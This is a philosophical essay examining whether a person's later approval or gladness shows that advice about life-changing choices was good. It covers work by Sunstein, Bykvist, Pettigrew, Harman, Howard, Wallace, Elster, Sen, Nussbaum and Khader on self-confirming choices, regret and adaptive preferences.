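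- **Clear preferences beforehand.** Edna, a professor, thinks that joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but never gets round to it. The university starts to enrol staff automatically, and she is glad.
- **Problems of self-control.** Ted, the smoker who quits because of the pictures on the packets, belongs here.
- **Preferences that the nudge produces, or contentment with either result.** Mary's default health plan is cheap and covers little. She prefers it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world her default is an expensive plan that covers more, and she prefers that one.

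Edna and Ted approve both before and after the nudge, so the test works for them, but it can't be used to decide which plan to give Mary. Sunstein's example closest to life-changing advice is Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. He will have it if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose by refusing, and he won't if she advises against it and stresses what he could lose by going ahead. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will think he is better off either way, so his gratitude can't show the doctor whether her advice was good.

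Sunstein thinks the test is still useful for ruling out options. For example, an employer moves the salads to the front of the canteen, and Gretchen, who used to enjoy heavier meals, now chooses salad and likes it. If she had disliked it, the nudge would have failed the test. To choose among the remaining options, he suggests investigating people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people actively choose for themselves.

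Looking at what well-informed people choose seems sensible for health plans, but it is less helpful for the woman of 32. If most well-informed people in her position have a child, she learns what such people tend to want before they choose. But if the choice is self-confirming, those who decided against having a child will be just as convinced that they were right.

Mary and Thomas also differ from the woman in having no preference to begin with. She leans towards staying childless, by 6 to 4, and perhaps this should break the tie. Pettigrew describes a reader choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel, who will be equally glad afterwards of whichever he reads. He would now much rather read the romance, so Pettigrew thinks he should. This is good advice about novels, but it follows the earlier self's preference. It also depends on the reader's later selves being equally pleased,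 whereas the woman's ratings are 9 and 7. Whether her present lean should outweigh that difference depends on how to weigh an earlier self against later ones.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the test is indeterminate for some life-changing decisions because people might be happy with either choice. They suggest that welfare criteria might settle these cases, but acknowledge serious questions about incommensurability, the lack of a common measure for two goods.

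A small bonus shows how incommensurable options differ from equal ones. If parenthood and childlessness were exactly equal for the woman, an extra £500 attached to either should decide the matter, which would be strange. If she doesn't think either life is better, and the £500 doesn't change that, then she doesn't think they are exactly equal either. A welfare criterion would have to compare lives that seem incommensurable in this way. It might still help in some cases, such as when one of the lives is likely to make her seriously depressed.

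If we appeal to welfare, we also need a theory of what makes a life go well again. An endorsement standard would then avoid that question only when the later selves agree.

### Could reflection make the later selves agree?

The philosopher Krister Bykvist considers several solutions to the problem. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) gives the example of a self-frustrating choice, where you will prefer being unmarried if you marry and prefer being married if you stay unmarried. A companion paper, *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007), adds a self-confirming choice between teaching philosophy in Oxford and playing the fiddle professionally in Sweden.

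We could ask what each later self would prefer after reflection, with full information about both lives. Bykvist thinks this would help some people. A bachelor may want to marry only on condition that he would still want it once married, so he loses interest if he learns that he wouldn't. But people's ideals don't usually depend on whether they will continue to hold them. Someone who thinks marriage is sacred doesn't think it is sacred only if he keeps believing so. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future even if he no longer cares about honesty by then. Suppose the childless woman of 40 has devoted herself to painting. If she learned that she would have cared less about painting as a mother, she might still value it just as much. Her two later selves could therefore disagree even if both were fully informed.

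Bykvist objects to satisfying only the later self who will actually exist, because which life is better would then depend on which one the woman chooses. Having a child would be better for her if she has one, but not if she doesn't. She would need to know what she was going to choose before she could apply this rule, so it couldn't help her decide.

### Judging each life by the self who lives it

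Bykvist's own solution starts from the claim that how you would feel about a life you never lead is irrelevant to how good that life is for you. What matters is how you feel about a life when you are leading it. He sets out the ratings in a grid, with a row for each possible self and a column for each life. For the woman, the grid is:

| | Rating of life with a child | Rating of life without a child |
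|---|---|---|
| If she has a child | **9** | 3 |
| If she stays childless | 4 | **7** |

Bykvist compares only the two numbers on the diagonal, in bold, which are each self's rating of the life she actually has. Since 9 is more than 7, having a child would be better for her.

The diagonal rule can also handle self-frustrating choices. Suppose the man would rate city life at 5 and village life at 9 if he lived in the city, but village life at 5 and city life at 6 if he lived in the village. He would prefer the other place wherever he lived, but the diagonal numbers are both 5, so by this rule the two lives are equally good for him.

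The rule can also favor a choice that neither later self prefers. In one of Bykvist's cases, applied here to the woman, she would as a mother rate having a child at 0 and not having one at −2. If she stayed childless, she would rate having a child at 8 and not having one at 6. Both later selves prefer having the child, so by the standard of later endorsement she should have one. But she would feel neutral about her life as a mother, whereas she would like her life if she stayed childless. Bykvist concludes that the childless life is better for her.

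Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion with a dinner menu. One pill makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more. The other makes you hate lemon sorbet, and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less. You can have the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by chocolate ice cream. You will prefer chocolate whichever you choose, but you should obviously choose the first menu, because you will love what you eat. If that is right, later endorsement can mislead an adviser even where it gives a clear answer, because it depends only on which option the later self prefers.

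Dennis McKerlie, in his comments on Bykvist's 2006 paper, thinks the other numbers in the grid can matter because of regret. His example is someone who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never writing a book that properly expressed his best ideas. One simple way to include regret is to take each self's rating of his own life and subtract the amount by which he rates the other life higher. The man from the village would regret moving by 9 − 5 = 4 points and staying by 6 − 5 = 1. City life then scores 5 − 4 = 1 and village life 5 − 1 = 4, so he should stay.

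Bykvist replies that this counts regret twice. The man's 5 for city life is supposed to be his attitude to that life as a whole, including the evenings he spends wishing he were back in the village. This reply seems right if the ratings cover everything. But someone answering a quick question about his satisfaction may not have his regrets in mind, and then McKerlie's correction would add what the rating left out.

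Bykvist also shows that subtracting regret can produce strange results. Suppose the man loves his life and rates it at 20, but can imagine a blissful one that he rates at 100. His regret is 80 points, so his life scores −60, even if the blissful life was never available to him.

McKerlie also suggested that unfulfilled wishes might make a person's life worse even if he feels no regret. The mother still gives childlessness a 3, so she would be missing something she sees as good. Bykvist answers that "the absence of a good does not make a bad". If McKerlie were right, even a man living the best life he can think of would be made worse off by every other life he finds attractive.

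Another weakness is that the grid leaves out the woman's present ratings, 4 and 6. Bykvist assumes for simplicity that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout a given life, so his model contains no earlier self. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, criticises a later version of the rule that covers attitudes changing over time. A young person who likes grapes but expects to dislike them when old probably doesn't mind whether her older self gets any. Moreno agrees that in such cases each self should judge only her own period. But if the young self does mind what happens later, Moreno sees no good reason to ignore this when we ask how well things are going for her now. The woman of 32 may mind a great deal about becoming someone who has given up painting.

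### Choosing the option endorsed more strongly

The diagonal rule is a precise form of a simpler reply, that if both later selves would approve, one should choose the option that would win the stronger approval. "Stronger" could mean how highly each self rates her own life, or how far she prefers it to the alternative. On the original figures, both measures favour having a child, since 9 is more than 7 and a margin of six is more than three. But the measures can conflict. If the mother rated having a child at 9 and not having one at 8, and the childless woman rated them at 2 and 7, the ratings would favour having a child but the margins would favour staying childless.

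Pettigrew gives a good reason to prefer the ratings to the margin between them. A reader has no present preference between a bleak novel and a frothy one. Whichever he reads will absorb him so much that he ends up glad he chose it, but the bleak one will leave him in low spirits. To add figures, suppose that after reading the bleak novel he would rate having read it at 2 and having read the frothy one at −5. After reading the frothy novel, he would rate having read it at 8 and having read the bleak one at 6. The margin is larger for the bleak novel, at 7 against 2, but Pettigrew thinks he should read the frothy one, and this seems right.

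Both measures work only if a point means the same to both selves, which we have assumed so far. Without that assumption, we could multiply both of the childless woman's ratings by three, giving 12 for having a child and 21 for not having one. This would be like switching from feet to inches. Her preferences would stay the same, and so would their strength relative to one another. But the childless woman's 21 is more than the mother's 9, and her margin of 9 is more than the mother's 6, so both measures would now favour staying childless. We can't tell from the woman's preferences in each life which set of numbers to use.

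Bykvist accepts that his rule needs a comparison between possible selves. He points out that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also suggests setting the zero of each self's scale at something that self is indifferent to. This gives both scales the same zero, but it doesn't fix the size of a point. Multiplying every rating on a scale by three leaves its zero unchanged, so the childless woman's ratings could be 4 and 7 or 12 and 21.

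Baumann doubts that there is any fact about which of two contented selves is better satisfied. One method gives each self's worst option a 0 and her best option a 1. Suppose someone's life scores 0.78, and she then hears of an option better than any she had considered. Her score might drop to 0.58, although nothing in her life has got worse. Baumann infers that such scores make sense only relative to the options a person considers. Simone as a mother would consider different options from Simone without a child, so comparing their scores would be like calling a high jumper a better athlete than a marathon runner because the jumper came second and the runner came third.

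He argues similarly about happiness. If Simone is capable of greater happiness without a child, an event might bring her closer to her maximum as a mother than as a childless woman, but it wouldn't follow that the event would make her happier as a mother. But saying that one self is capable of greater happiness than the other already compares them. The argument therefore counts against measuring each self by her own maximum, but doesn't show that comparison is impossible.

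Baumann's point about standards is harder to answer. Many people would have called Wittgenstein's life unhappy, but he is said to have judged it wonderful at the end. Simone's two later selves may likewise judge happiness by different standards, and each may be happier than the other by her own standard. Baumann doesn't claim to have proved comparison impossible, and he allows comparisons between a good life and a bad one. For example, he would be miserable in the French Foreign Legion and civilian life would suit him, so he can safely stay at home. Bykvist also notes that his rule needs no common unit when a person would like one life and dislike the other. The comparison is most doubtful when both lives would be good, as they would be for the woman of 32.

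Suppose someone solves this problem and shows that 9 and 7 are on one scale. At 40, the childless woman could accept that she would have been more enthusiastic as a mother and still be glad that she has no child. On the diagonal rule she chose the worse life, even though she knows all the facts and approves of her choice. Anyone who accepts this is judging the answer by a theory of welfare in which the better life is the one whose owner would like it more, and no longer by her approval.

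## Does being glad of a choice show that it was right?

The woman's approval at 40 might be a sign that one life is better for her than another, even if her approval doesn't make it better. People often rely on such signs. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she could work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. The same reasoning seems to help with larger decisions, such as whether to take a well-paid job with eighty-hour weeks or a job that pays enough and leaves time for a family.

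In its simplest form, the reasoning has one premise:

1. If I do this, I'll be glad I did it.
2. So I should do it.

Here, a person is "glad" of a choice if, all things considered, she prefers what she did to what would have happened otherwise. This is a preference rather than a mood, so she could be glad of the choice even on a miserable day.

Harman then imagines a 14-year-old girl who is thinking of conceiving a child. If she does, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited, so the premise is true of her. But she should wait, because she would be a more capable mother later and could more easily get an education first. The reasoning that worked for the paper fails here, and it isn't obvious which step is wrong.

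### The principle behind the reasoning

To get from the premise to the conclusion, we need some reason to defer to preferences we expect to have. Harman suggests a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. If you reasonably believe that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or to evaluate them, you should prefer it now. The full argument is then:

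1. If I choose this option, I will later prefer to have chosen it, and this preference will be reasonable and not based on misleading evidence.
2. I should now prefer what I expect to prefer later under those conditions (Reflection for Desires).
3. So I should now prefer this option.
4. So I should choose it.

The principle's conditions exclude some cases in which being glad later is clearly no reason to make a choice. For example, an explorer may know that an expedition will produce misleading evidence of a great discovery, which will convince her that the trip was worth the expense. Strictly speaking, the principle also applies only to someone who has already decided, because her later preference depends on what she chooses and she can't predict it while she is undecided.

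A similar principle for beliefs is quite plausible. If you know that tomorrow you will have better evidence and will reasonably think rain 80 per cent likely, you should think so today, because your later self is like an expert whose opinion you have heard in advance. Harman thinks this may work for beliefs because they always aim at the truth, which doesn't change between now and then. But whom a person loves does change, and this can change what it is reasonable for her to prefer.

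### The young mother and the deaf child

Suppose the girl has a daughter at 14. Years later she may admit that it would have been much better to wait, because she would have had an easier life and loved a later child just as much. She still prefers what happened, because otherwise her daughter wouldn't exist. Harman considers this preference entirely reasonable. When the girl makes the choice, however, she has no daughter to love, so she doesn't yet have the reason that will later justify her preference.

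You could object that the mother's preference favours something better, since her daughter is better off for having been born. Harman's other main case avoids this objection. Stevie is a deaf baby whose parents must decide whether to give him a cochlear implant, which would enable him to understand speech. Without it, he will probably be a happy adult whose friendships and interests owe a lot to Deaf culture. His parents will love him as he is and won't wish he had become someone very different. With the implant, he would be the same person with a different character. Harman believes that hearing would have been better for Stevie and for everyone concerned. If so, parents who decide against the implant will later reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about.

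Many deaf people reject the claim that hearing is better, as does the philosopher Dana Howard, who thinks it needs much more argument. Harman needs the claim for her stronger conclusion, that a preference can be reasonable even when its object is worse in every relevant way. She can refute Reflection for Desires without it, as long as it is false that the parents *ought* to prefer that Stevie go without the implant. Most readers will probably find the 14-year-old girl a more convincing case.

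The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would then love the child she had in her twenties. Harman argues that this doesn't make both choices acceptable, because having a child at 14 would be unreasonable however glad she was afterwards. So being glad of a choice doesn't show that it was acceptable, let alone right.

Comparing how glad Mary would be of each choice doesn't help much either. She has four children and is barely making ends meet, and a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will find the thought of life without it unbearable, but if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad, because people don't feel strongly about having been prudent. Under a rule of picking the choice she would be gladder of, Mary should have the child.

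Harman concludes that being glad of a choice is good evidence that it was right, unless something defeats that evidence. The evidence fails if the gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. It also fails if the gladness would come from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. None of these problems arises in the example of the woman working on her paper. Working on it is the better way to spend the evening, which is why she should do it and why she will be glad she did.

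This is a problem for the strict version of later endorsement, on which approval makes an answer good. If an adviser had told the girl to conceive, she would later be glad she had listened, but the advice would still have been bad. A defender of the standard could ask her to judge the advice instead of the result. Howard (2015) makes a similar distinction in *Transforming Others*, using the example of a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and wins. The child may be happy about the money without thinking the bet was justified. Likewise, the young mother could be glad she took the advice and still say the adviser was wrong. Asking her about the advice seems better, but she can answer only if she has some idea of what made the decision bad, and she can't get that from her gladness.

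### How far back does gladness reach?

R. Jay Wallace's book *The View from Here* (2013) gives a more radical account of attachment. Wallace uses "affirmation" for a preference, similar to an intention, that something in the past not have been different. If you affirm an event, you are committed to leaving it as it was even if you could change it. *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace 2016) says that loving someone involves affirming that they exist, which commits you to affirming whatever was necessary for their existence. The young mother is therefore committed to affirming her decision to conceive. But her affirmation doesn't justify the decision, which was wrong when she made it.

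The commitment extends beyond her own decisions. Suppose her grandparents met in a refugee camp. Without the war, they wouldn't have met and her daughter wouldn't exist, so her love for her daughter seems to commit her to affirming the war. Wallace accepts this kind of conclusion. He thinks that, for all we know, our attachments commit us to affirming terrible atrocities, and he calls this view a modest form of nihilism. Attachment to projects has the same effect. If you are devoted to an expensive activity, you are committed to affirming the social conditions that made it possible, even if they were unjust.

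If Wallace is right, we can learn very little about a parent's decision from her affirming it, because she would be committed to affirming almost anything that led to her having her child.

One might object that love doesn't require this much. Someone with a transplanted heart can be glad to have it and still wish that the donor's accident had never happened. Wallace could reply that this is inconsistent. If she prefers, all things considered, to be alive, and knows that she would have died without the accident, she can't also prefer, all things considered, that it hadn't happened. Harman accepts a similar consistency requirement. So the objection succeeds only if love doesn't always involve an all-things-considered preference that the loved person exist, whatever the harm to others.

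If someone asked the young mother whether she would undo a war that killed millions, she might say yes with horror, or have no settled preference, and neither answer seems to show that she doesn't love her daughter. Harman claims only that it *can* be reasonable to prefer the child one has. She adds that parents may love a child and still wish the child had been spared a terrible ordeal, even one that helped to form her character. In *Replies*, Wallace describes the attitudes he focuses on as "extreme" forms. When parents say they are glad they had children, they probably mean something weaker. Their gladness may then be some evidence that the choice was right, though Harman's argument shows that love can make parents glad even of a bad choice.

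### Comparing the possible futures

Howard agrees with Harman that the reasoning about Stevie fails, but disagrees about why. If we ignored gladness whenever it came from love or a change of character, we couldn't use it for most of the decisions where people want to use it. Howard thinks the mistake is to consider only one possible future.

She is mainly interested in decisions parents make for their children, such as insisting on piano lessons because "you'll be glad". Her most alarming example comes from A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini family explained on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically. The son seems glad that his father did it, and perhaps the father could have predicted this.

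Howard proposes that a choice is justified if the person will reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Harman's choice to work that evening passes this test if she would have regretted watching the film. But suppose the alternative was to catch up with an old friend. She would have been glad either way, so being glad that she worked wouldn't show that working was better. This example involves no new attachment or change of character, so Howard seems right that we have to look at both futures even for ordinary choices.

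Her test doesn't settle whether Stevie should have the implant, because he would reasonably be glad either way. His parents have to decide on other grounds, and so does the woman of 32 if her choice is self-confirming.

The test doesn't settle the clown's case either, since he would also have been glad if his father had left his legs alone. Howard reaches a verdict by discounting one of these two attitudes. By breaking his son's legs, the father removed most of the other lives his son could have had, so the son's gladness might be only a way of coping with what was left. This suspicion is reasonable, but it concerns how the gladness arose, which comparing the two futures wouldn't have revealed.

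Pettigrew has two other objections. In the earlier example, the 32-year-old woman would, as a mother, rate having a child 9 and not having one 3. If she reasons that she will be glad she had a child, she uses only these ratings.

Pettigrew objects that this ignores her present preference for staying childless. Like Bykvist, he also thinks she should instead compare the 9 with the 7 she would give a childless life if she lived it.

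Pettigrew applies this to Deborah, who wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. She will love whichever child she has, and Pettigrew assumes that she will later rate her situation equally highly either way. Her present preference for a child without the illness then breaks the tie, so she should wait. He reaches this answer without treating love as a special source of error.

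Pettigrew calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning "always deeply mistaken", even for someone choosing between going for a run and watching a film. This seems right if the reasoning is meant to be valid as it stands. But Harman offers it only as evidence, and for most runs the missing premises are true: the runner doesn't strongly prefer the film, and he will feel better after the run than after the film.

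Deborah's case also gives a reason to keep Harman's explanation. Suppose the child's illness made Deborah so protective that she rated life with the sick child slightly higher than she would have rated life with the healthy one. Pettigrew would count that extra approval in favour of conceiving now, and would have to rely on her present preference to outweigh it. Harman would say that it comes from her love for a child who doesn't exist yet, so it gives her no reason to conceive now. It would be odd if loving the child strongly enough could make conceiving now the right decision.

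### Is regret better evidence?

If attachment makes people glad even of bad choices, regret felt despite attachment may be better evidence about a choice than gladness is. Howard (2021), in *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, suggests that reports of regret could be more reliable than reports of endorsement, because people are good at adapting to their circumstances and protecting themselves from self-blame. She notes that psychologists have done little research on this difference.

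Some invented figures show how large the difference could be. Suppose that, of 1,000 parents, having a child was a good choice for 500 and a bad one for the other 500. Because parents grow attached to their children, only 30 per cent of those who chose badly regret it, compared with 2 per cent of those who chose well.

| | Regret it | Glad of it |
|---|---|---|
| Good choice (500) | 10 | 490 |
| Bad choice (500) | 150 | 350 |

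Of the 160 parents with regrets, 150 (94 per cent) chose badly. Of the 840 who are glad, only 490 (58 per cent) chose well. Before hearing from a parent, we would have put the chance that she chose well at 50 per cent, so learning that she is glad raises it only slightly.

This depends on regret being rare among people who chose well, and there are at least three reasons why it might not be.

Bad luck can make someone regret a choice that was not a mistake. Howard imagines selling a $5 lottery ticket to her butcher for $20. The ticket has a 0.001 per cent chance of winning a million dollars, so it is worth about $10 on average, and selling it is sensible. Then it wins. Howard thinks her regret is warranted, even though she made no mistake given the odds. A parent's regret may likewise come from an event that nobody could have foreseen. But if the same bad luck happens to many parents, the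 woman of 32 should take it into account, because it is evidence about the odds.

People can also regret a choice because it changed them. Howard regrets tasting a very good wine because she can no longer enjoy the cheap wine she used to like. A more serious example comes from patients with recurrent lymphoma who had high-dose chemotherapy and a stem cell transplant. Beforehand, they often felt they had no choice because they saw death as the only alternative. Afterwards, a significant number said they wouldn't consent to the treatment again. They may have discovered how bad it was, or it may have changed how much they valued survival compared with comfort. Howard thinks their regret can show a new patient that the pain may be of a kind she can't imagine, even if she has had chemotherapy before. But Howard doesn't infer from this regret that the earlier patients made a mistake.

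Finally, people may idealise the life they didn't choose. Howard says we tend to overvalue goods we lack. A lawyer who never retrained can picture himself comforting grateful patients and leave out the night shifts. Suppose this meant that 10 per cent of the parents who chose well regretted their choice, rather than 2 per cent. Of the 200 regretful parents, 50 would then have chosen well and 150, or 75 per cent, would have chosen badly. Regret would still be better evidence than gladness, but by a smaller margin.

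What people regret also matters. In a case Howard takes from Kate Greasley's work on abortion, 80 per cent of the people who buy a certain car wish they hadn't. This should worry a buyer, because the car probably has some fault that he already cares about. If he learns that the fault is rapid depreciation, and he has already allowed for that, their regret gives him no further reason not to buy. Similarly, the woman of 32 learns more from hearing that parents regret losing touch with their friends than from hearing only that they have regrets.

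She would also need to know how often people regret the alternative. Someone may regret buying a house and also regret renting one, so a high rate of regret about one option doesn't show that the other is better. Measured rates of regret also depend on what people are willing to say, and a parent who is ashamed of her regret may report being glad. Howard points out that social norms treat regret about an abortion differently from regret about having a child, which makes figures comparing the two hard to trust.

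Warnings about regret can also do harm. *Transformative Experiences, Anticipatory Regret, and Informed Consent*, a paper on abortion and sterilisation, argues that anticipating regret can be productive when the patient does it herself but pernicious when someone else does it on her behalf. A doctor who tells a patient seeking sterilisation that she will regret it may be passing on useful evidence or just expressing disapproval.

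### A change of career

Harman's main examples depend on love for a particular person. If the lawyer becomes a nurse, nobody will exist because of his decision, and he can probably admit more easily than a parent that he chose badly. Suppose that 70 per cent of people who make a bad career change regret it, compared with 10 per cent of those who make a good one. If good and bad changes are equally common, 75 per cent of the people who are glad chose well, against 58 per cent for parents. The lawyer's later gladness would be much better evidence than the woman's.

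Attachment still plays some part. Wallace counts the projects that give our lives meaning among our attachments. After five years on the wards, the lawyer may be proud of his work and fond of his colleagues. If he has married one of them, he will have much the same difficulty as a parent in wishing he had chosen differently.

We can reduce this problem by asking him whether he would still be glad if he had trained at another hospital and worked with other people. If so, his gladness is probably about nursing. This test is harder to apply to a mother. She might be able to say whether she would be equally glad to have had some other child, but she would find it hard to set aside the child she has.

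A choice may also change the chooser's character. Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't now mind what others would call her "laziness" and "wimpiness", and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value these changes. She thinks it would be bad reasoning to join because she would later be glad she had, even though her gladness would not come from a new love.

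The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that Harman refutes Reflection for Desires only for preferences that depend on love. She replies that once the general principle is false, we have no reason to believe a restricted version of it. This is too quick, because a principle can fail in one kind of case for a reason that doesn't apply in others. We need to know whether something like love also shapes preferences about careers. In the army example something does, since the woman would be judging her old character by the standards of her new one. But that isn't true of every career choice. Someone who takes a job with shorter hours because he already wants to see his family, and is later glad that he sees them, has simply got what he wanted.

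Pettigrew describes a case between these two. Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation for her local council. She now values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and police work would suit her less well than conservation because it allows very little self-direction. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace, so she would probably come to value conformity more as a police officer and be content. She might well be just as content at any other police station, so asking about different colleagues wouldn't reveal the problem. Her gladness would be good evidence that police work suits the person she had become, but it wouldn't give her a reason now to want to become that person.

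## When is contentment only adjustment to poor options?

Aneri had two jobs to choose from. If the police had been the only employer in her town, she might have come to like the work just as much, and we might suspect that she liked it because she had no alternative. An *adaptive preference* is one shaped by a person's limited options. Such preferences are a problem for any standard based on later endorsement, because a person who learns to approve of whatever she is left with will approve of bad advice as readily as good advice.

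### The fox and the grapes

The term "adaptive preference" comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides they are sour. Elster uses the fable to criticize utilitarian theories that judge a social arrangement by how far it satisfies people's wants. On such a theory, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't harm him, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he believes he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

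Elster thinks this change happens without the fox noticing. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that the change relieves the discomfort of wanting something he can't have. Elster contrasts it with *character planning*, in which someone deliberately changes what he wants to fit what he can get. The fox would be planning his character if he admitted that the grapes were sweet and out of reach, and then tried to acquire a taste for the blackberries lower down.

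Elster opens his chapter with La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends with the question of whether the fox didn't do better than to complain. In one way he did, because he is no longer miserable, and he may be as content as the fox with the blackberries. But if somebody left a ladder against the trellis, the fox who knows the grapes are sweet would climb it, while the one who thinks they are sour would walk past.

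If the fox's only problem is a false belief about grapes, he is in the same position as Fred with his two boxes. Somebody can give him a grape, and informed endorsement will then favour the ladder. But suppose he has no false belief and has stopped wanting grapes because wanting them was painful. This kind of adaptation is harder for an endorsement standard to handle, because the fox will still approve of a life without grapes when he knows all the facts about them.

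### Contentment as a measure of welfare

The economist Amartya Sen used adaptation to argue against measuring people's welfare by their happiness or by how far they get what they want. Someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter can still score well on both measures, he wrote, if she has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) reports Sen's best-known evidence, from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. When asked about their health, 48.5 per cent of widowers called it ill or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did. A health service that relied on these answers would have treated the widowers first, although the widows had more malnutrition and related illnesses.

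Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed an alternative, the capability approach, which focuses on what people are really able to do and be. A widow who can't get enough to eat lacks an important capability even if she says she is satisfied.

This is a strong argument about how to distribute food and doctors, but it less clearly shows that the widows were wrong about their own lives. Begon, following the philosopher Serene Khader, points out that a widow who gives her food to her children may be acting rationally. She may care more about them than about herself, or expect them to look after her when she is old. Begon therefore distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". A preference can be a poor guide to the person's own interests or a poor guide to what society owes her. The widow's preference may be adaptive only in the second sense. The woman of 32 is asking which life would be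 good for her, so an adviser has to show that a preference is adaptive in the first sense before setting it aside.

### Is there a changed preference at all?

Joan was a bridge engineer until she was 31. When her son was born, her husband and his parents pressed her to stay at home, and her firm refused to let her work part-time. She resigned. At 45 she says she is content and wouldn't want her life to be different. By the standard of later endorsement, anyone who advised her to resign gave her good advice.

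Before testing Joan's contentment, we need to know what she means by it. Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) describes three mistakes that outsiders make about people in Joan's position. One is to treat a choice among bad options as a preference among all options. Joan may mean only that staying at home was better than working full-time with no help. If so, she would have taken a part-time job at 31 and might take one now, and her preferences have not adapted.

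Another mistake is to overlook a tradeoff. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection to avoid angering her husband. She does care about HIV, but she would lose her income and her physical safety if she refused him. The third mistake is to confuse an unfamiliar way of life with a deprived one, as an observer devoted to her own career might do with Joan.

Baber (2017) argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that critics of preference-based theories have misunderstood what a preference is. Poor women often choose things that are bad for them because the alternatives are worse, and they would prefer a better life if they could have one. A theory that equates welfare with satisfied preferences can then explain why they are badly off, since they aren't getting what they prefer. On this view, genuine adaptive preferences exist but are less common than many writers suggest.

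So an adviser should first ask Joan whether she would have taken a part-time job if her firm had offered one. Suppose she says she might have taken it then, but wouldn't now, even if it were offered. Then her preference does seem to have changed, and we need a way to decide whether her approval still counts.

### Testing how the preference arose

A process test is based on the history of the preference. In Elster's version, Joan's contentment is defective if it formed in response to losing her career, without her noticing. Begon mentions two other versions. In one, the preference is defective only if she couldn't have formed it consciously. In the other, it is defective if it doesn't fit her other beliefs and preferences, as when a fox who likes sweet fruit turns down sweet grapes.

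We can turn these ideas into a test by asking Joan whether she still approves of her contentment now that she knows how it came about. Suppose she told herself for years that engineering had been mostly paperwork. Then she finds her old notebooks, sees how much she loved it, and is upset. Her contentment fails the test. Suppose instead that she grieved for her career for two years, saw that she couldn't have it back, and deliberately built a life she would like, with a choir and an allotment. She already knows all this and approves, so her contentment passes.

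Nussbaum thinks this kind of test examines the wrong thing. Many children hope to become the best opera singer or basketball player in the world, and most give up that hope without deciding to, yet nobody distrusts the careers they want as adults. Elster's version would make these adult preferences suspect, along with many others that people acquired without noticing. The version that depends on Joan's approval avoids this problem, because few adults are dismayed to learn how they stopped wanting to be opera singers.

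### Testing what the preference is for

Nussbaum proposes to judge a change in preferences by its content instead, and considers it a problem only if it leads people to prefer something they shouldn't. For example, SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in India, made educational videos to show women that they had more options than they thought. We regard the result as progress, but we wouldn't if the videos had worked in the same way to teach women to hide in the house all day. Nussbaum infers that we are relying on a view about which goods matter, including self-respect and economic agency.

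Martha Nussbaum has a list of central capabilities that she thinks everyone should have. When a society decides what to provide, she would disregard a person's preference for being without one of them if it came from habit, but would count an equally unreflective preference for having it.

This test doesn't require Joan to have a job, since a capability is an opportunity to do something. Begon gives the example of a celibate monk who sees the value of being able to have a sex life but chooses not to have one. If Joan could work and would rather not, she is like the monk. But her contentment fails the test if her husband controls all the money, she couldn't take a job without his permission, and she thinks this is how a marriage should be.

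Khader defines an adaptive preference by both its content and its history. It must be inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing and have formed in conditions that don't favour such flourishing. She words a third requirement in two ways. In the version that Ann Cudd's review of the book quotes, we believe the person might be persuaded to change the preference if she examined it and lived in better conditions. In the version that Robeyns quotes, we don't think she would have formed it in better conditions.

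These wordings can lead to different conclusions. After 14 years away from engineering, Joan may be impossible to persuade to want it back, even though she would never have lost interest if her firm had been more flexible. Judging her contentment by whether she could now be persuaded leaves more of the decision to her than judging it by whether she would have lost interest at a more flexible firm.

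Khader deliberately keeps her idea of flourishing vague and minimal so that people from different cultures can agree on it. But if Joan is healthy and safe, has friends and can spend money as she likes, her life probably meets that minimal standard. By Khader's standard, then, her contentment isn't adaptive, however hard her husband's family pressed her. To call it adaptive, we would need a richer theory, such as one on which a good life includes using one's main talents, and many people would reject that theory.

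The two tests can disagree in either direction:

| Joan at 45 | Does her approval count on a process test? | Does it count on a content test? |
|---|---|---|
| She talked herself into thinking engineering was dull, is upset to realise it, and is free to go back | No | Yes |
| She grieved, then deliberately built a new life, and is free to go back | Yes | Yes |
| She has no money of her own, thinks wives shouldn't, and still thinks so after hearing how she came to believe it | Yes | No |

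### What the tests do to an endorsement standard

An endorsement standard can include a process test, under which Joan's approval counts unless she would withdraw it on learning how it was formed. Joan remains the judge of her own life, and an adviser doesn't need an opinion on whether engineering is better than a choir and an allotment.

The Joan in the last row is the difficult case. Someone explains to her that she came to believe wives shouldn't have money because her husband's family punished any other view. She replies that she was spoiled when she married and is grateful to them for correcting her. She is sincere, but she is judging their treatment of her by the values it gave her. A partial adaptation may collapse when the person learns how it came about, but a thorough one will survive, so the test works worst where the pressure was most effective. The test also relies on somebody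 giving her an accurate history, and an adviser who had helped to change her values, whether a relative or an AI system, would be a poor choice.

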